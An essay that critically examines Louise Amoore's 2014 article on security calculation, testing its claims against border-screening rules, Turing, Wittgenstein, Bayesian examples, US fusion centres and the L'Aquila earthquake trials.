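# Louise Amoore's "Security and the Incalculable" and decision under uncertainty

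## Possibilistic risk in Amoore's work before 2014

Louise Amoore is a political geographer at Durham University who studies how states use data to decide whom to stop, search or turn away. From 2017 to 2023 she sat on the committee that advises the British Home Office on the ethics of biometrics and forensics, and the British Academy elected her a fellow in 2023. In her *Security Dialogue* article *Security and the incalculable* (2014), she argues that security agencies treat every uncertain future as something they can calculate, and that the finished calculation hides the fallible judgement people put into it.

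The article belongs to critical security studies. Scholars in this field ask who gets to call something a threat, by what techniques, and who is harmed as a result, rather than taking the threat as given and asking how best to counter it. By 2010 many of them were writing about risk. Claudia Aradau (2010), reviewing *War in an Age of Risk* by Christopher Coker, described a move away from deterrence and imminent danger towards prevention, pre-emption and precaution. Amoore's contribution was to look closely at the software, and the 2014 article grew out of two earlier works in which she did so.

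### From the likely to the imaginable

The later of the two is a book, *The Politics of Possibility* (2013). It starts from a change that Amoore dates to September 11, 2001. Since then, in her account, "low probability, high consequence" events have become grounds for action. Officials imagine a terrorist attack, a flood or a financial collapse and respond to it as a possibility. This can be called possibilistic risk, which means acting on a possible future event because someone can imagine it and link it to data, whatever its odds.

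Statistical probability, unlike possibilistic risk, requires a long run of comparable cases. An insurer pricing a motor policy counts the accidents among many similar drivers, divides by the number of drivers and charges accordingly. There is no such run of cases for attacks on the scale of September 11.

Still, reasoning about a very improbable event can be probabilistic. Suppose an official puts the yearly chance of some disaster at one in 100,000 and its cost at £10 billion. The expected loss is £100,000 a year, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to that sum each year on prevention. The reasoning becomes possibilistic when the probability no longer affects the decision. The official would then act the same way at one in a million, or with no figure at all, because a plausible story connects the disaster to data already on file.

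In 1921 the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for cases in which people know the odds or can measure them, and "uncertainty" for cases in which they cannot. Knight's uncertainty is a state of knowledge, whereas possibilistic risk is something an agency does. Its staff often face uncertainty in Knight's sense, but they produce a score anyway and act on it.

Amoore's possibilistic risk shares only a name with the mathematical theory of possibility, which Lotfi Zadeh proposed in 1978. That theory gives each event a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two degrees, whereas the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add. An attack tomorrow and no attack tomorrow can therefore both have possibility 1, which is how the theory expresses complete ignorance. Amoore does not use this theory, and nothing in her account of border systems suggests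 that their designers did.

### How an association rule works

The mechanism is easiest to see in *Data derivatives* (2011), an article that Amoore reworked as the second chapter of the 2013 book. In 2009 she interviewed software designers, consultants and officials in London and Brussels. Several worked on e-Borders, a British programme that gave a risk score or flag to people entering or leaving the country. Airlines supplied a short record with each passenger's name, passport number and flight details, as well as the passenger name record, which is created at booking and can run to 40 items.

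Designers join such items with association rules, which have the form "if A and B occur together, then flag C" and link the items without any claim that one causes another. In one of Amoore's examples, if a passenger has travelled to Pakistan and stayed more than three months, and a third party paid for the flight, then the rule is to raise a risk flag and detain. In another, two tickets bought on one credit card for seats that are not together lead to a set of questions. She offers these as examples of what a rule may look like, not as lines from the e-Borders code. They show that each item can mean little alone, since many people have their fares paid by somebody else.

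An offline team will, in one designer's words, "run the analytics and work out the best set of rules", and a guard at the airport later sees a flag on a screen. Amoore calls that flag a data derivative, meaning a risk flag, score or map that analysts infer from fragments of data and that officials then use separately from those data. She is drawing on financial derivatives, which let a trader deal in an asset's price movements without owning the asset. A guard can likewise act on a flag without seeing the bookings behind it. The passenger's name hardly matters, and one designer told her, "We can stop them before we know it."

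Amoore applies this to privacy law. When a dispute between Europe and the United States reduced the passenger record from 34 fields to 19, the change protected the underlying data but, in her view, did not address the flag. The border agency said it was not hoarding data anyway: "We are throwing the straw away." Her argument seems half right. A flag does outlive the data that produced it, but a rule that needs a passenger's choice of meal cannot run once a regulator has had meal choices filtered out, as Canada's privacy commissioner did, so what the authorities may collect still matters.

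The rules draw on the intuition of customs officers. An e-Borders official described an officer who could scan pages of data on sea routes. A journey in many legs between ports, paid for in cash, looks like an anomaly, but the officer could see that it was perfectly normal for a contract seaman on the way home. "That is what we are trying to do," the official said, "to automate that kind of intuition".

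The intuition in the story cleared somebody, though people usually remember the phrase for what it suggests about machine suspicion. The designers wanted the officer's sense of which oddities are harmless as much as any sense of which are sinister. To get it, they questioned immigration and customs staff, police and counter-terror officers in what Amoore's interviewees called a "rapid fire Q & A". They asked what the age range should be for the drug mules route, and whether a seating pattern should count when the ticket is one-way. Each answer was somebody's judgement, and the guard's screen shows none of the questions.

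### The ski routes

One rule flagged passengers whose ticket was one-way, paid for by a third party and booked less than five days before travel. Flags began to cluster around ski routes, because the rule was mistakenly picking out injured holidaymakers whose insurers had bought them last-minute tickets home.

The designers kept the rule but added an exception for particular flight routes. The old rule was roughly "if third-party payment and one-way and under five days, then flag". In the new version, the same three items no longer carried the same risk on those routes.

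For Amoore, this shows that a false alarm can never count as an error in such a system, because every wrongly flagged traveller is used to refine the rules. The norm changes, and what counts as abnormal is, as an e-Borders official put it, "only self-evident on this particular day". Critics who document a thousand false alarms, expecting to embarrass the agency, may find that it welcomes them as data for improving the system.

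But "indifference to error", her phrase for the attitude behind the amendment, does not fit what happened. Somebody noticed that the flags were wrong and thought they were worth correcting. Somebody also worked out why they were wrong: injury leads to repatriation, which leads to a late one-way ticket on an insurer's account. The repair depended on this causal explanation, even though the rule itself contained no causes.

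### What looks out of place

Officials who no longer take their standard from a count of past cases need another way to decide which link deserves attention. The philosopher Robin James takes this up in two essays on the blog It's Her Factory. The first, *Aesthetics and Horizon in Possibilist/Post-Probabilist Neoliberalisms*, starts from Amoore's remark in the 2013 book that officials attend to something that "feels right" or "looks out of place". James explains where such a feeling comes from using the term "horizon" from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. A horizon is the background of habits and expectations, built up through repeated experience, from within which each of us perceives. Even if officials draw no statistical norm from past events, they may bring past patterns back in through their own sense of how things normally look.

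James's second essay, *Possibilist Speculation and Spotify Personas*, splits the procedure into two steps. First the software sets out an array of possibilities, and then people pick out the ones that do not feel right. For example, James argues that the American border agency's search for terrorists among arriving travellers makes sense only to people who already associate terrorism with non-white and non-Western people, and not with white nationalists. James finds the same second step at the music service Spotify, whose designers gave faces, clothes and names to invented types of listener.

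At least one case in Amoore's own material supports James. After the London bombings of July 2005, Tony Blair, then prime minister, asked for the pilot version of e-Borders to cover flights between Pakistan and London. Amoore reports that the association rule then included a new person of interest, "the British citizen of Pakistani origin".

James goes further and holds that reliance on such judgements "guarantees" a future that reproduces existing relations of domination. The examples do not support so strong a claim, since the seaman and the skiers both benefited from somebody's familiarity with ordinary life. A defender of James could fairly reply that seamen and skiers are exactly the people a British official finds it easy to recognise as ordinary. To assess that reply, one would want to know whether families who spent three months with relatives in Pakistan were also granted an exception.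 Amoore reports no such case, though a handful of interviews might not have turned one up.

### Whether the rules leave probability behind

The commercial history of the technique gives a reason to doubt the "beyond" in the 2013 book's subtitle, "Risk and Security Beyond Probability". The book's account of this history drew the attention of Marijn Hoijtink, who studies the convergence of security and commerce and reviewed the book for the journal Krisis as *Risk, Commerce, Authority* (2014). Amoore follows designers of fraud-detection algorithms from casinos and insurance into homeland security. In 2011 she had already described a firm that sold the British government tools first built for "customer intelligence", and had traced the data derivative to retail data mining.

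Retail analysts usually judge an association rule of the form "if A and B, then C" by its support and its confidence. Support is the share of all shopping baskets that contain A, B and C. Confidence is the share of baskets with A and B that also contain C. If 50 baskets in 1,000 hold bread and butter, and 40 of those 50 also hold milk, the rule "if bread and butter, then milk" has a support of 4% and a confidence of 80%. Confidence is an estimate of a conditional probability, the chance of C given A and B.

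At the border the estimate is unreliable because C almost never happens. If attackers made ten of 100 million journeys, even a rule that flagged nine of the ten and only 0.1% of everybody else would flag about 100,000 innocent passengers, or some 11,000 for every attacker flagged. In reality, nobody has ten known cases to test a rule against. Designers can count false alarms, because officers question flagged passengers and usually find them harmless, but they learn that the rule missed an attacker only when that person attacks. Almost all the feedback therefore concerns false alarms, and designers can keep reducing these without learning whether the rule finds terrorists.

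Amoore is right, then, about the choice of what to look for. No frequency of attacks underlies a rule about third-party tickets and long stays in Pakistan. But maintaining the rules does require statistics. A designer changes a rule because it misfires too often in some place, and "too often" is a statistical judgement. The people she interviewed used statistical terms themselves. One of the questions in their rapid-fire sessions was whether "the 50%+ risk score" was useful at a given time of day, and nobody can answer that without counting. A European official told her that data on passengers who raise no alarm serve to show "how normal people travel", which is a frequency distribution.

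Amoore could answer that the 50% marks the point at which a guard should act, not the chance that a passenger is an attacker, and that a score can rank people for action without estimating anything. This is true, but it supports only a narrower claim, that the agencies stopped relying on the probability of an attack while still using the frequencies of the alarm. Parts of the book fit this claim better than its subtitle does. The first chapter is titled "Probabilities for a World of Possibility", and in a sentence that James quotes, Amoore traces the new possibilities to the doubt "always already present within mathematical probability".

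### What changes in 2014

Amoore makes that last thought the main one in her 2014 article, *Security and the Incalculable*. Near the beginning of the accepted manuscript, whose wording may differ from the printed version, she plainly denies that security calculation has overturned number, science and probability in favour of imagination and conjecture. She associates the view she rejects with François Ewald, a theorist of insurance whose 2002 essay on precaution concerns decisions that people must take on mere suspicion, and with Aradau and Rens van Munster, whose *Politics of Catastrophe* (2011) is about how governments deal with the unknown.

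On her new account, agencies made probability more flexible by letting analysts use "conditional" and "subjective" probabilities, which they revise by judgement as new information comes in. She argues that mathematics could accommodate this because intuition had always been part of it, citing Alan Turing's pairing of intuition with ingenuity.

If all mathematics mixes intuition and calculation, an agency that counts its false alarms is no longer an exception to the theory, which resolves most of the difficulty about the ski routes. Critics also can no longer easily object that officials have abandoned science for guesswork. But the mixture alone then cannot distinguish a border algorithm from a census table or an insurer's tariff. Amoore needs something else to show what is distinctive about security, and she looks for it in how analysts combine the pieces.

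Her vocabulary changes accordingly. In the manuscript, Amoore writes of "combinatorial possibilities", a phrase she takes from the mathematician Keith Devlin. She uses it for the many ways a calculation can link one item to another, whether in an association rule or in the branches of an event tree. She now writes that security calculations aim less at imagining possible futures than at "the arrangement of possible combinations".

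## How calculation combines intuition, rules and links

Amoore traces a calculation from its designers to the officer who uses it. Someone first senses that certain things go together, and a programmer then writes that hunch as a rule that software can apply automatically to millions of records. She argues that by the time an officer sees a result, the links between the figures matter much more than the figures themselves.

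*Security and the Incalculable* illustrates this with a talk from a 2002 workshop on mathematics and homeland security. The speaker describes software that sorts through websites, one of them in Pakistan, looking for "different characteristics we are interested in", such as financial support and Islamic leaders. Programmers have written these characteristics into the rules, and the software returns a profile of the site, along with leads to other sites. A person has to decide that a mention of an Islamic leader is interesting, after which the software can find more mentions on its own. In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks asked for a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination", and Amoore sees software of this kind as the result.

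### Turing's two faculties

Amoore calls the hunch "intuition" and the rule "ingenuity", terms she takes from Alan Turing, the mathematician whose abstract machines of 1936 underlie the modern computer. Turing wrote in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) that mathematical reasoning combines the two. Intuition consists of making spontaneous judgements that do not come from conscious reasoning. Ingenuity supports intuition by arranging propositions, or drawing figures, so well that nobody can seriously doubt the intuitive steps that remain. His example is that every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. A mathematician may see this by intuition, and a detailed proof then reaches the same result. The proof also relies on intuitive judgements, but they are less open to criticism than the original one.

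Turing wrote in his 1939 paper that intuition's judgements are "often but by no means invariably correct". Amoore, citing his letters to the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman, says these judgements "invariably" lead to "correct" solutions, and likens intuition to "inspiration". *The Essential Turing* (2004), edited by Jack Copeland, includes two of the five letters, and Turing doesn't make this claim in either. "Inspiration" is Newman's word, and Turing suspects that Newman is using it for what Turing had called ingenuity. The claim that intuition is invariably correct could be in one of the other three letters, but it looks more like the 1939 sentence with "by no means" left out.

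The slip works against Amoore's own argument, which needs intuition to be fallible, as it is in the version Turing published. If intuition were always right, a rule that copied it would be safe, and it would hardly matter that a guard's screen hides where the rule came from.

Amoore also uses "ingenuity" differently from Turing, to mean building the rule that makes a hunch repeatable. In a formal logic, as Turing describes it, the rules are already there and permit many next steps at each point in a proof. Ingenuity means choosing the profitable ones, much as a chess player picks a good move from the legal ones. With unlimited time, a mathematician could manage without it by working through every proof the rules allow until the right one turned up, so that "ingenuity is replaced by patience". But patience cannot replace the intuition needed to accept the rules in the first place. On Turing's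 terms, then, an association rule running at an airport involves somebody's past intuition and a great deal of patience, but no ingenuity.

A footnote in the 1939 paper raises a harder problem for Amoore. Turing says he is leaving out "that most important faculty which distinguishes topics of interest from others", because he treats the mathematician's job as simply deciding whether propositions are true or false. But the workshop speaker was picking topics of interest, so the judgement Amoore most wants to expose belongs to the faculty Turing set aside. That judgement is also harder to check than a hunch about primes, which a proof can confirm. No proof can settle whether an Islamic leader's name on a website is a sign of anything.

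Other passages in Turing suit Amoore's argument better. In a footnote, she mentions the "choice machines" of his 1936 paper, which halt until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice. She suggests thinking of security algorithms as full of such choices, made by the people who write the code and the analysts who act on its output. In a passage from his 1939 paper that she does not quote, Turing wants a logic that will "show quite clearly when a step makes use of intuition", since no logic can eliminate intuition altogether. Amoore complains that security software hides such steps. Turing also saw the convenience of hiding them. In a 1947 lecture that she does quote, he said that once somebody has worked out a subroutine, everyone can "forget then how it is done".

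### Wittgenstein on grammar

Amoore draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein for the claim that links matter more than numbers. Turing attended Wittgenstein's Cambridge lectures on mathematics in 1939. The published text, *Wittgenstein's Lectures on the Foundations of Mathematics, Cambridge, 1939*, is based on four listeners' notes, so it is risky to rely heavily on single words.

Her article opens with an exchange from these lectures. Turing remarks that one can make predictions from the mathematical theory. Wittgenstein agrees, but asks what sort of predictions, and how the mathematics is related to them. Lupacchini (2026) makes clear in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games* that they are discussing the mathematical theory of chess. Wittgenstein holds that this theory by itself predicts nothing, though people can make predictions "by means of it". For example, it is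 a theorem that a king and a single knight cannot checkmate a lone king, but we can use it to predict what will happen in an actual game only if the players keep to the rules.

In a later lecture he calls "2 + 2 = 4" grammatical and denies that it is about 2. In his view, anyone looking for the reality behind 30 × 30 = 900 should look at how people apply it. Amoore takes from this her idea of a grammar, the rules of combination that give numbers a use. In security the grammar consists of "if", "and" and "then". For example, if a traveller was once refused a visa, and a certain associate's name also turns up, then a risk is inferred. This happens regardless of the quality of the two items, and she concludes that a number can be "empty of meaningful content" and still function.

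Amoore's best illustration is how analysts grade what they find online. They give each item a letter for its type and a number from 1 to 4 for how far they can verify the source. A Twitter feed might be an x4. If they link it to an a1, such as a named person on a European alerts index, their confidence in it changes. They think of the weaker item as "enhanced" or "cleaned" by the stronger one. Sometimes they are right, because two independent signs together can be stronger evidence than either alone. But the feed adds evidence only if it would be less likely to exist if the suspicion were false. If it is gossip that anybody might have posted, linking it to the a1 does not strengthen the case.

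Wittgenstein gives little support for concluding "it is empty" from "it has a use". In a remark that Lupacchini quotes, he holds that it is the use of signs outside mathematics, "and so the meaning of the signs", that turns a game with signs into mathematics. On that view, the meaning of a risk score lies in what guards do with it. If they start detaining people at 50, a score of 49 means something very different from a score of 50.

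The philosopher Juliet Floyd (2023) explains in *"Surveyability" in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing* that the grammar of calculating also requires a calculation to end, with certainty, at a result that everyone shares. People who disagree about a sum can settle the disagreement by checking it. Security analysts can all agree in this way that 0.1 × 0.3 is 0.03, but they have no comparable way of agreeing that 0.1 was the right figure to start from.

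### The event tree

Those figures come from Amoore's main worked example, an event tree, which is a branching diagram that gives a probability to each step following an initial event. She found it in a glossary that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote for its analysts. The initial event is an attempted attack, which guards may stop. If they fail, security equipment may still stop it. In Amoore's manuscript, the guards fail with probability 0.1 and the equipment with probability 0.3. Guards therefore stop 90% of attempts and equipment stops another 7% (0.1 × 0.7), leaving 3% (0.1 × 0.3) that succeed.

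The tree starts from an attempt, so 3% is the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. If somebody makes one attempt every hundred years, the chance of a successful attack in any one year is about 0.03%. Amoore's imagined critic, who asks what "a 3% chance of attack" means, therefore misdescribes the figure. Amoore also calls it an a posteriori probability, but it isn't a posterior in the Bayesian sense, because an analyst calculated it by multiplying two failure rates and nobody has revised it in light of new evidence.

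These slips do not damage her main point, and in one respect the tree supports it. The 0.3 has to be the equipment's failure rate when the guards have already failed. Suppose that guards usually fail because an insider has let the attackers in and switched off the alarms. The equipment might then fail nine times in ten, and the result would triple to 9%, though only the link between the two branches has changed. But the result would also be 9% if the guards missed three attempts in ten rather than one and the equipment still failed 30% of the time, so the tree gives no reason to rank links above numbers.

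The glossary also offers a little evidence about the change in thinking that Amoore describes. DHS (2010), the second edition of the *Risk Lexicon*, marks event trees, conditional probability, subjective probability and Bayesian probability as new since 2008, which fits her account of analysts loosening their idea of probability. But it also marks "frequentist probability", the traditional kind based on how often things happen, as new, so the department seems to have been adding the whole range of probability terms at once.

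### Bayes's theorem and the two planes

Bayes's theorem, from an essay by Thomas Bayes published in 1763, is a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Let *x* be the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence. Let *y* be the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and *z* the chance if it is false. The new probability, or posterior, is *xy* / (*xy* + *z*(1 − *x*)).

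Amoore quotes an example from the forecaster Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Silver estimates that on the morning of September 11, the chance of terrorists crashing planes into Manhattan buildings would have seemed to be 0.005% (*x* = 0.00005). Planes had hit buildings there by accident twice in the previous 25,000 days, or about once in 12,500 days (*z* = 0.00008). If an attack is certain to produce a crash (*y* = 1), the probability of an attack after the first plane hits is 38%. With 38% as the new prior, the second plane raises the probability to 99.99%.

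The accident rate in this example comes from a count, but the 0.005% is a subjective probability, which DHS defines as a "personal judgment" or "degree of belief". Amoore is right that the theorem lets the observer's judgement into the calculation, and that this is not new. Citing the historian of science Lorraine Daston, she notes that eighteenth-century mathematicians calculated with belief as well as chance.

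We can test whether the observer's choice of number matters by making Silver's prior ten times smaller and recalculating.

| Prior chance of an attack | After the first plane | After the second plane |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 38% | 99.99% |
| 0.0005% | 6% | 99.9% |

The choice of prior hardly matters after the second plane hits, as Amoore would expect. It matters a good deal between the two crashes, because an official who believes there is a 6% chance of an attack may wait for more news, while one who believes the chance is 38% probably will not.

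The last column also assumes that accidents are not linked, though fog or a faulty navigation beacon could cause two in one morning. If the chance of a second accident that morning, after one accident, were 1 in 100, the second plane would raise the 38% to about 98%, but the 6% only to about 86%. So the starting number matters more when an analyst can rely less on the links.

Most security work relies on far weaker evidence than a plane hitting a tower. That first crash multiplied the odds of an attack by 12,500. The hypothetical border rule described earlier, which flagged 90% of attackers and 0.1% of everyone else, multiplies the odds by only 900, far too little to make up for how rare attackers are. With evidence like this, the result depends heavily on the prior, which is the figure analysts know least about.

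### The fusion centres

Amoore's evidence that criticism of the data has no effect comes from the American fusion centres, more than 70 offices in which police and other agencies pool intelligence. In October 2012 a Senate subcommittee published the results of a two-year investigation of the centres. Its staff reviewed more than 600 unclassified reports spanning a year, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*. They found the intelligence "oftentimes shoddy, rarely timely" and more often than not unrelated to terrorism, and they could not identify any alert that concerned a terrorist threat. Estimates of federal spending on the centres ranged from under $300 million to $1.4 billion because the Department of Homeland Security could not say how much it had spent.

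Amoore calls the centres "data analytics-driven" and treats their failure as a failure of security calculation. But the faults that the investigators found were largely human. According to ASIS International's *Problems at Fusion Centers Tied to Poor Training* (2012), DHS officials at the centres had received no more than five days' training in intelligence reporting, and some passed on poor reports as a result. One centre wrote a report about a Muslim community group's list of recommended books. Software may have supplied some of the leads, but an algorithm seems unlikely to have contributed to that report.

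Amoore could reply that calculation does not require a computer. She quotes Wittgenstein's remark that Turing's machines "are humans who calculate", and an official who works through a checklist of suspicious signs is following a procedure by hand. But these officials had five days of training, which suggests that they had too little procedure, so the case cannot show that a well-built routine keeps running regardless of the quality of its contents.

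The response to the report fits her argument better. Dansky (2012), of the American Civil Liberties Union, noted that the subcommittee's own parent committee soon denounced the report and praised the centres for a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". DHS called the report outdated and inaccurate, and said it ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. The criticism did fail, but none of the centres' defenders said that the content of the centres' reports was unimportant. They pointed to other results instead, which suggests they thought results were what they had to defend.

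### Precision and accuracy

Amoore's own explanation of why such criticism fails draws on a 1995 essay by Daston. Accuracy is the fit between a number and the world. Precision is the clarity of a concept, and it "by itself stipulates nothing about whether and how these concepts match the world". Two people can doubt a figure and still understand the same thing by it. The 3% in the event tree is precise in this sense, because anyone can recompute it, but it may still be badly wrong.

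The DHS *Risk Lexicon* illustrates the demand for precision in its call for "precise and unambiguous language". The IADC Lexicon, a glossary from the trade association of drilling contractors, reproduces its entry on subjective probability. A safety engineer on an oil rig and a counter-terrorism analyst can now mean the same thing by a subjective probability, although neither can check the number.

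Amoore concludes from this that critics who attack how poor the data are are criticizing the wrong thing. In her view, what matters to an agency is that its procedure is precise, and a procedure can be precise whether or not its alerts match anything in the world.

The obvious reply is that courts and auditors can act on error rates. *The Senate Report on Fusion Center Fails to Ask or Answer* (2012), on the blog emptywheel, quotes the Senate investigators' view that the value of fusion centres should depend on the money spent "and the results obtained". By that standard the centres had failed. A judge reviewing a traveller's detention could similarly ask how often the flag has been right, but could do much less with the finding that a calculation has a political grammar. Precision even helps the critics, because the 3% comes with its branches and failure rates set out, so an outsider can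 see which figure to challenge, which isn't possible with an officer's unspoken hunch.

Amoore still has an answer, because an error rate depends on someone's decision about what to look for and doesn't test that decision. Software that finds every website mentioning an Islamic leader, and no others, has an error rate of zero. An auditor who checked only its accuracy would approve it without having to ask why anyone was looking for Islamic leaders.

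## What Amoore means by the incalculable

Amoore defines the incalculable as "that for which there can be no decision procedure in advance". A decision procedure is a fixed set of mechanical steps that answers every question of a given kind. This definition comes from mathematical logic, but *Security and the Incalculable* opens with an earthquake, where the word means that scientists had too little data to predict what would happen. Amoore treats a shortage of data and a missing procedure as one problem, but they have different causes and remedies, and her argument weakens where she moves from one to the other.

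### The earthquake at L'Aquila

In the winter of 2008–09, a long series of small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila, in central Italy. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, counts about fifty in January, at least sixty in February and more than a hundred in March, including a shock of magnitude 4.1 on 30 March. A local man, Giampaolo Giuliani, was predicting a large earthquake from radon gas readings. On 31 March, the national civil protection department brought a group of experts to the city to assess the danger.

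In a television interview recorded shortly before they met, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said that scientists had told him there was "no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy", according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. At 3:32 on the morning of 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Two weaker shocks had come in the hours before. People in L'Aquila traditionally went outdoors after a strong shock, and prosecutors argued that some had stayed in that night because officials had reassured them. Eos reported that the charges covered 29 of the deaths. On 22 October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

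Amoore reads the verdict as a sign of "an emerging form of responsibility to calculate the incalculable". The prosecutor had said he knew nobody could predict earthquakes, so on her account the court punished the scientists for failing to combine the tremor data with other factors, such as the fragility of old buildings, and draw an inference. She sees the same pressure in security, where the US Congressional Research Service warned that leaving available data unused "may appear to some as being negligent". She concedes in a footnote that no court had yet convicted anybody in national security for failing to imagine an attack.

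The trial judgment gives her some support. As Crispi explains, the court accepted that nobody can foresee the date, place or magnitude of an earthquake, but held that the defendants could have foreseen the "risk" of one. It found their analysis superficial, but did not appoint experts to establish what a seismologist could have known. Legal critics asked how anyone can foresee the damage from a shock without foreseeing the shock. Scientific American's commentary *The L Aquila Verdict* argues instead that the convictions were about poor communication. Both readings fit, because the court blamed the defendants for their analysis and for what the public heard.

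Amoore goes too far when she writes that the six scientists had no grounds to infer "anything at all about the future". Seismologists cannot say when a large earthquake will come, but they can estimate how often to expect one, so it is wrong to call earthquakes incalculable. Giulio Selvaggi, one of the six, told the appeal court that the experts had shown a map with L'Aquila in purple, the colour for the highest hazard. Maps of this kind commonly show the strength of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about 1 in 25,000 in any one week. If a run of small shocks multiplied that chance by 100, it would still be only 0.4%. That is probably too low to justify emptying a city, but it would be false to say there was "no danger".

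### What the appeals did to the example

Amoore's article went online in July 2014. On 10 November that year, an appeal court acquitted the six scientists. The Court of Cassation, Italy's court of last resort, confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to *Judgment of the Court of Cassation* by INGV, the national geophysics institute. De Bernardinis's conviction stood, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015), though the appeal judges had cut his sentence to two years. They had cleared him over 16 of the 29 deaths and found him guilty over the other 13.

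According to Crispi, the appeal judges found the trial court's purely legal test of the scientists' duties inadequate. The trial court had derived those duties from a statute that requires the civil protection service to forecast and prevent risks, but such a statute contains no method for assessing a swarm of tremors. The judges held that the trial court should have asked whether, on the best science of the time, the experts were right that nobody could foresee a stronger shock. They found no evidence that a different assessment had been possible.

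De Bernardinis's position was different because he had made a statement to the public. To connect his words with the deaths, the prosecution had relied on an anthropologist's theory about how official statements shape group behaviour. The appeal judges refused to treat this theory as a scientific law, and thought it pointless to look for any general law of human choices. They relied instead on the common experience that people tend to trust official advice backed by science. They then asked of each victim whether that person had been in the habit of going outside, had heard the reassurance and had stayed in because of it. Amoore could have used this as an example of judgement without a decision procedure.

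The outcome still damages her use of the case. De Bernardinis had announced a result that the data could not support, rather than refusing to calculate. According to the news agency AGI (2016), his superior, Guido Bertolaso, had wanted the message to "reassure" people. The courts cleared the scientists who said that earthquakes were unpredictable, but not the official who said there was no danger. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey told Physics World that this seemed "an appropriate criminal outcome". The outcome fits Amoore's belief that officials should admit the limits of what they know, but it counts against her diagnosis that "calculability is never in question".

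The Court of Cassation also rejected something close to possibilistic risk as a standard of guilt. The legal scholar Domenico Notaro discusses its judgment in a round table, Amato, Amato and colleagues (2017), *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico*. The court distinguished rules of care, which apply where people have some knowledge of how harm comes about, from precautionary rules, which apply where they have none. Only a breach of a rule of care can make somebody guilty of negligence. The court also moved away from its 2010 judgment on the landslides at Sarno, in which it had expected officials to assume the most destructive outcome imaginable.

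Sarno would have been a better example for Amoore than L'Aquila. Notaro doubts that the court's new approach will last, because the court still counts harm as foreseeable when it is merely possible, and judges could return from there to precaution. Amoore's worry about the direction of the law may therefore be justified, even though L'Aquila, her main example, was decided the other way.

According to L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti furono incauti* (2024), judges in a later civil case refused compensation for students who had died in the earthquake, on the ground that they had been careless. The judges found no confirmation that the experts, apart from De Bernardinis, had set out to reassure anyone. The ruling in effect placed the duty to act on an uncertain danger on the students.

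### Hilbert's question and Turing's answer

Amoore's formal definition concerns a difficulty that remains even when the data are complete. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*. The problem is to find a mechanical procedure that determines, in a finite number of steps, whether any given formula of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") is provable. Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists, shortly after the American logician Alonzo Church had reached the same result by another method.

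The usual modern version of the argument is about computer programs. If there were a program H that could always correctly determine whether any program would eventually stop on any given input, a programmer could use it to write a second program, D. Given the text of a program, D uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D runs for ever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs for ever". When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's answer. H is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

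Turing's version of the problem is to determine whether a machine ever prints the symbol 0. He showed how to write, for any machine, a formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints 0. A method for deciding whether any given formula is provable would therefore also determine whether any given machine ever prints 0, and no method can do that.

This rules out a single mechanical method that gives the right answer for every member of an infinite class, though many individual formulas are easy to decide. Turing's search through every possible proof will eventually confirm any provable formula. If a formula is not provable, the search may go on for ever, and nobody can tell whether to keep waiting.

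Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, quotes a passage from Turing's 1936 paper that makes the same contrast. Turing describes an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that no machine can compute. He says people might still calculate as many of its digits as they liked, "but not by a uniform process". From time to time they would need an essentially new method.

Amoore understands that people can solve particular cases of a problem that has no decision procedure. But she also writes as if a single puzzle could lack a decision procedure, which is impossible if the puzzle is a yes-or-no question. Either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which.

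### From logic to the airport

Amoore argues that security agencies write decision procedures for everything from border checks to automatic gates, and forget that such problems may have "no definitive decision procedure". She reasons roughly that some problems have no decision procedure, and that we cannot know in advance which ones they are. Whether a traveller is dangerous may be such a problem, so an agency that screens travellers by rule may be trying to do something impossible.

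Turing proved that some problems have no decision procedure. It is too strong to claim that we cannot know which ones, because logicians have classified a great many problems, even though they have no general method for doing so. For example, they can decide any formula built only from "and", "or" and "not" by drawing up a table of cases, and Turing himself proved that no procedure can decide every formula of first-order logic.

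The reasoning fails when applied to the traveller. A border system receives records with a limited number of fields, each of limited length, so the number of possible records is enormous but finite. Any finite list of cases has a decision procedure, even if it is only a table giving the right answer for each case. Nobody could build such a table for a 40-item passenger record, or would know what answers to put in it, but the theorem isn't about either of those difficulties. An attacker and a holidaymaker could also have identical records, in which case no table would be right. The records would then be missing the fact that distinguishes the two people, and the remedy would be more information.

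The step would still fail if the records were unlimited in length. In a 1948 report that Copeland quotes, Turing notes that the limit applies only to those unwilling "to tolerate an occasional wrong result", and border agencies tolerate thousands of false alarms. The theorem also does not show that a guard would do better than the software. Turing observed in 1950 that people had asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect is free of such limits.

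Amoore conflates the two difficulties in one sentence of *Security and the Incalculable*, where she writes of agencies confronting "the impossibility of a decision procedure" and gives "insufficient or inadequate data on terrorism events" as her example. A logician trying to decide a formula already has the whole formula, so more data would not help. An agency that is short of data can still write any number of procedures, but it has difficulty finding out which of them are any good.

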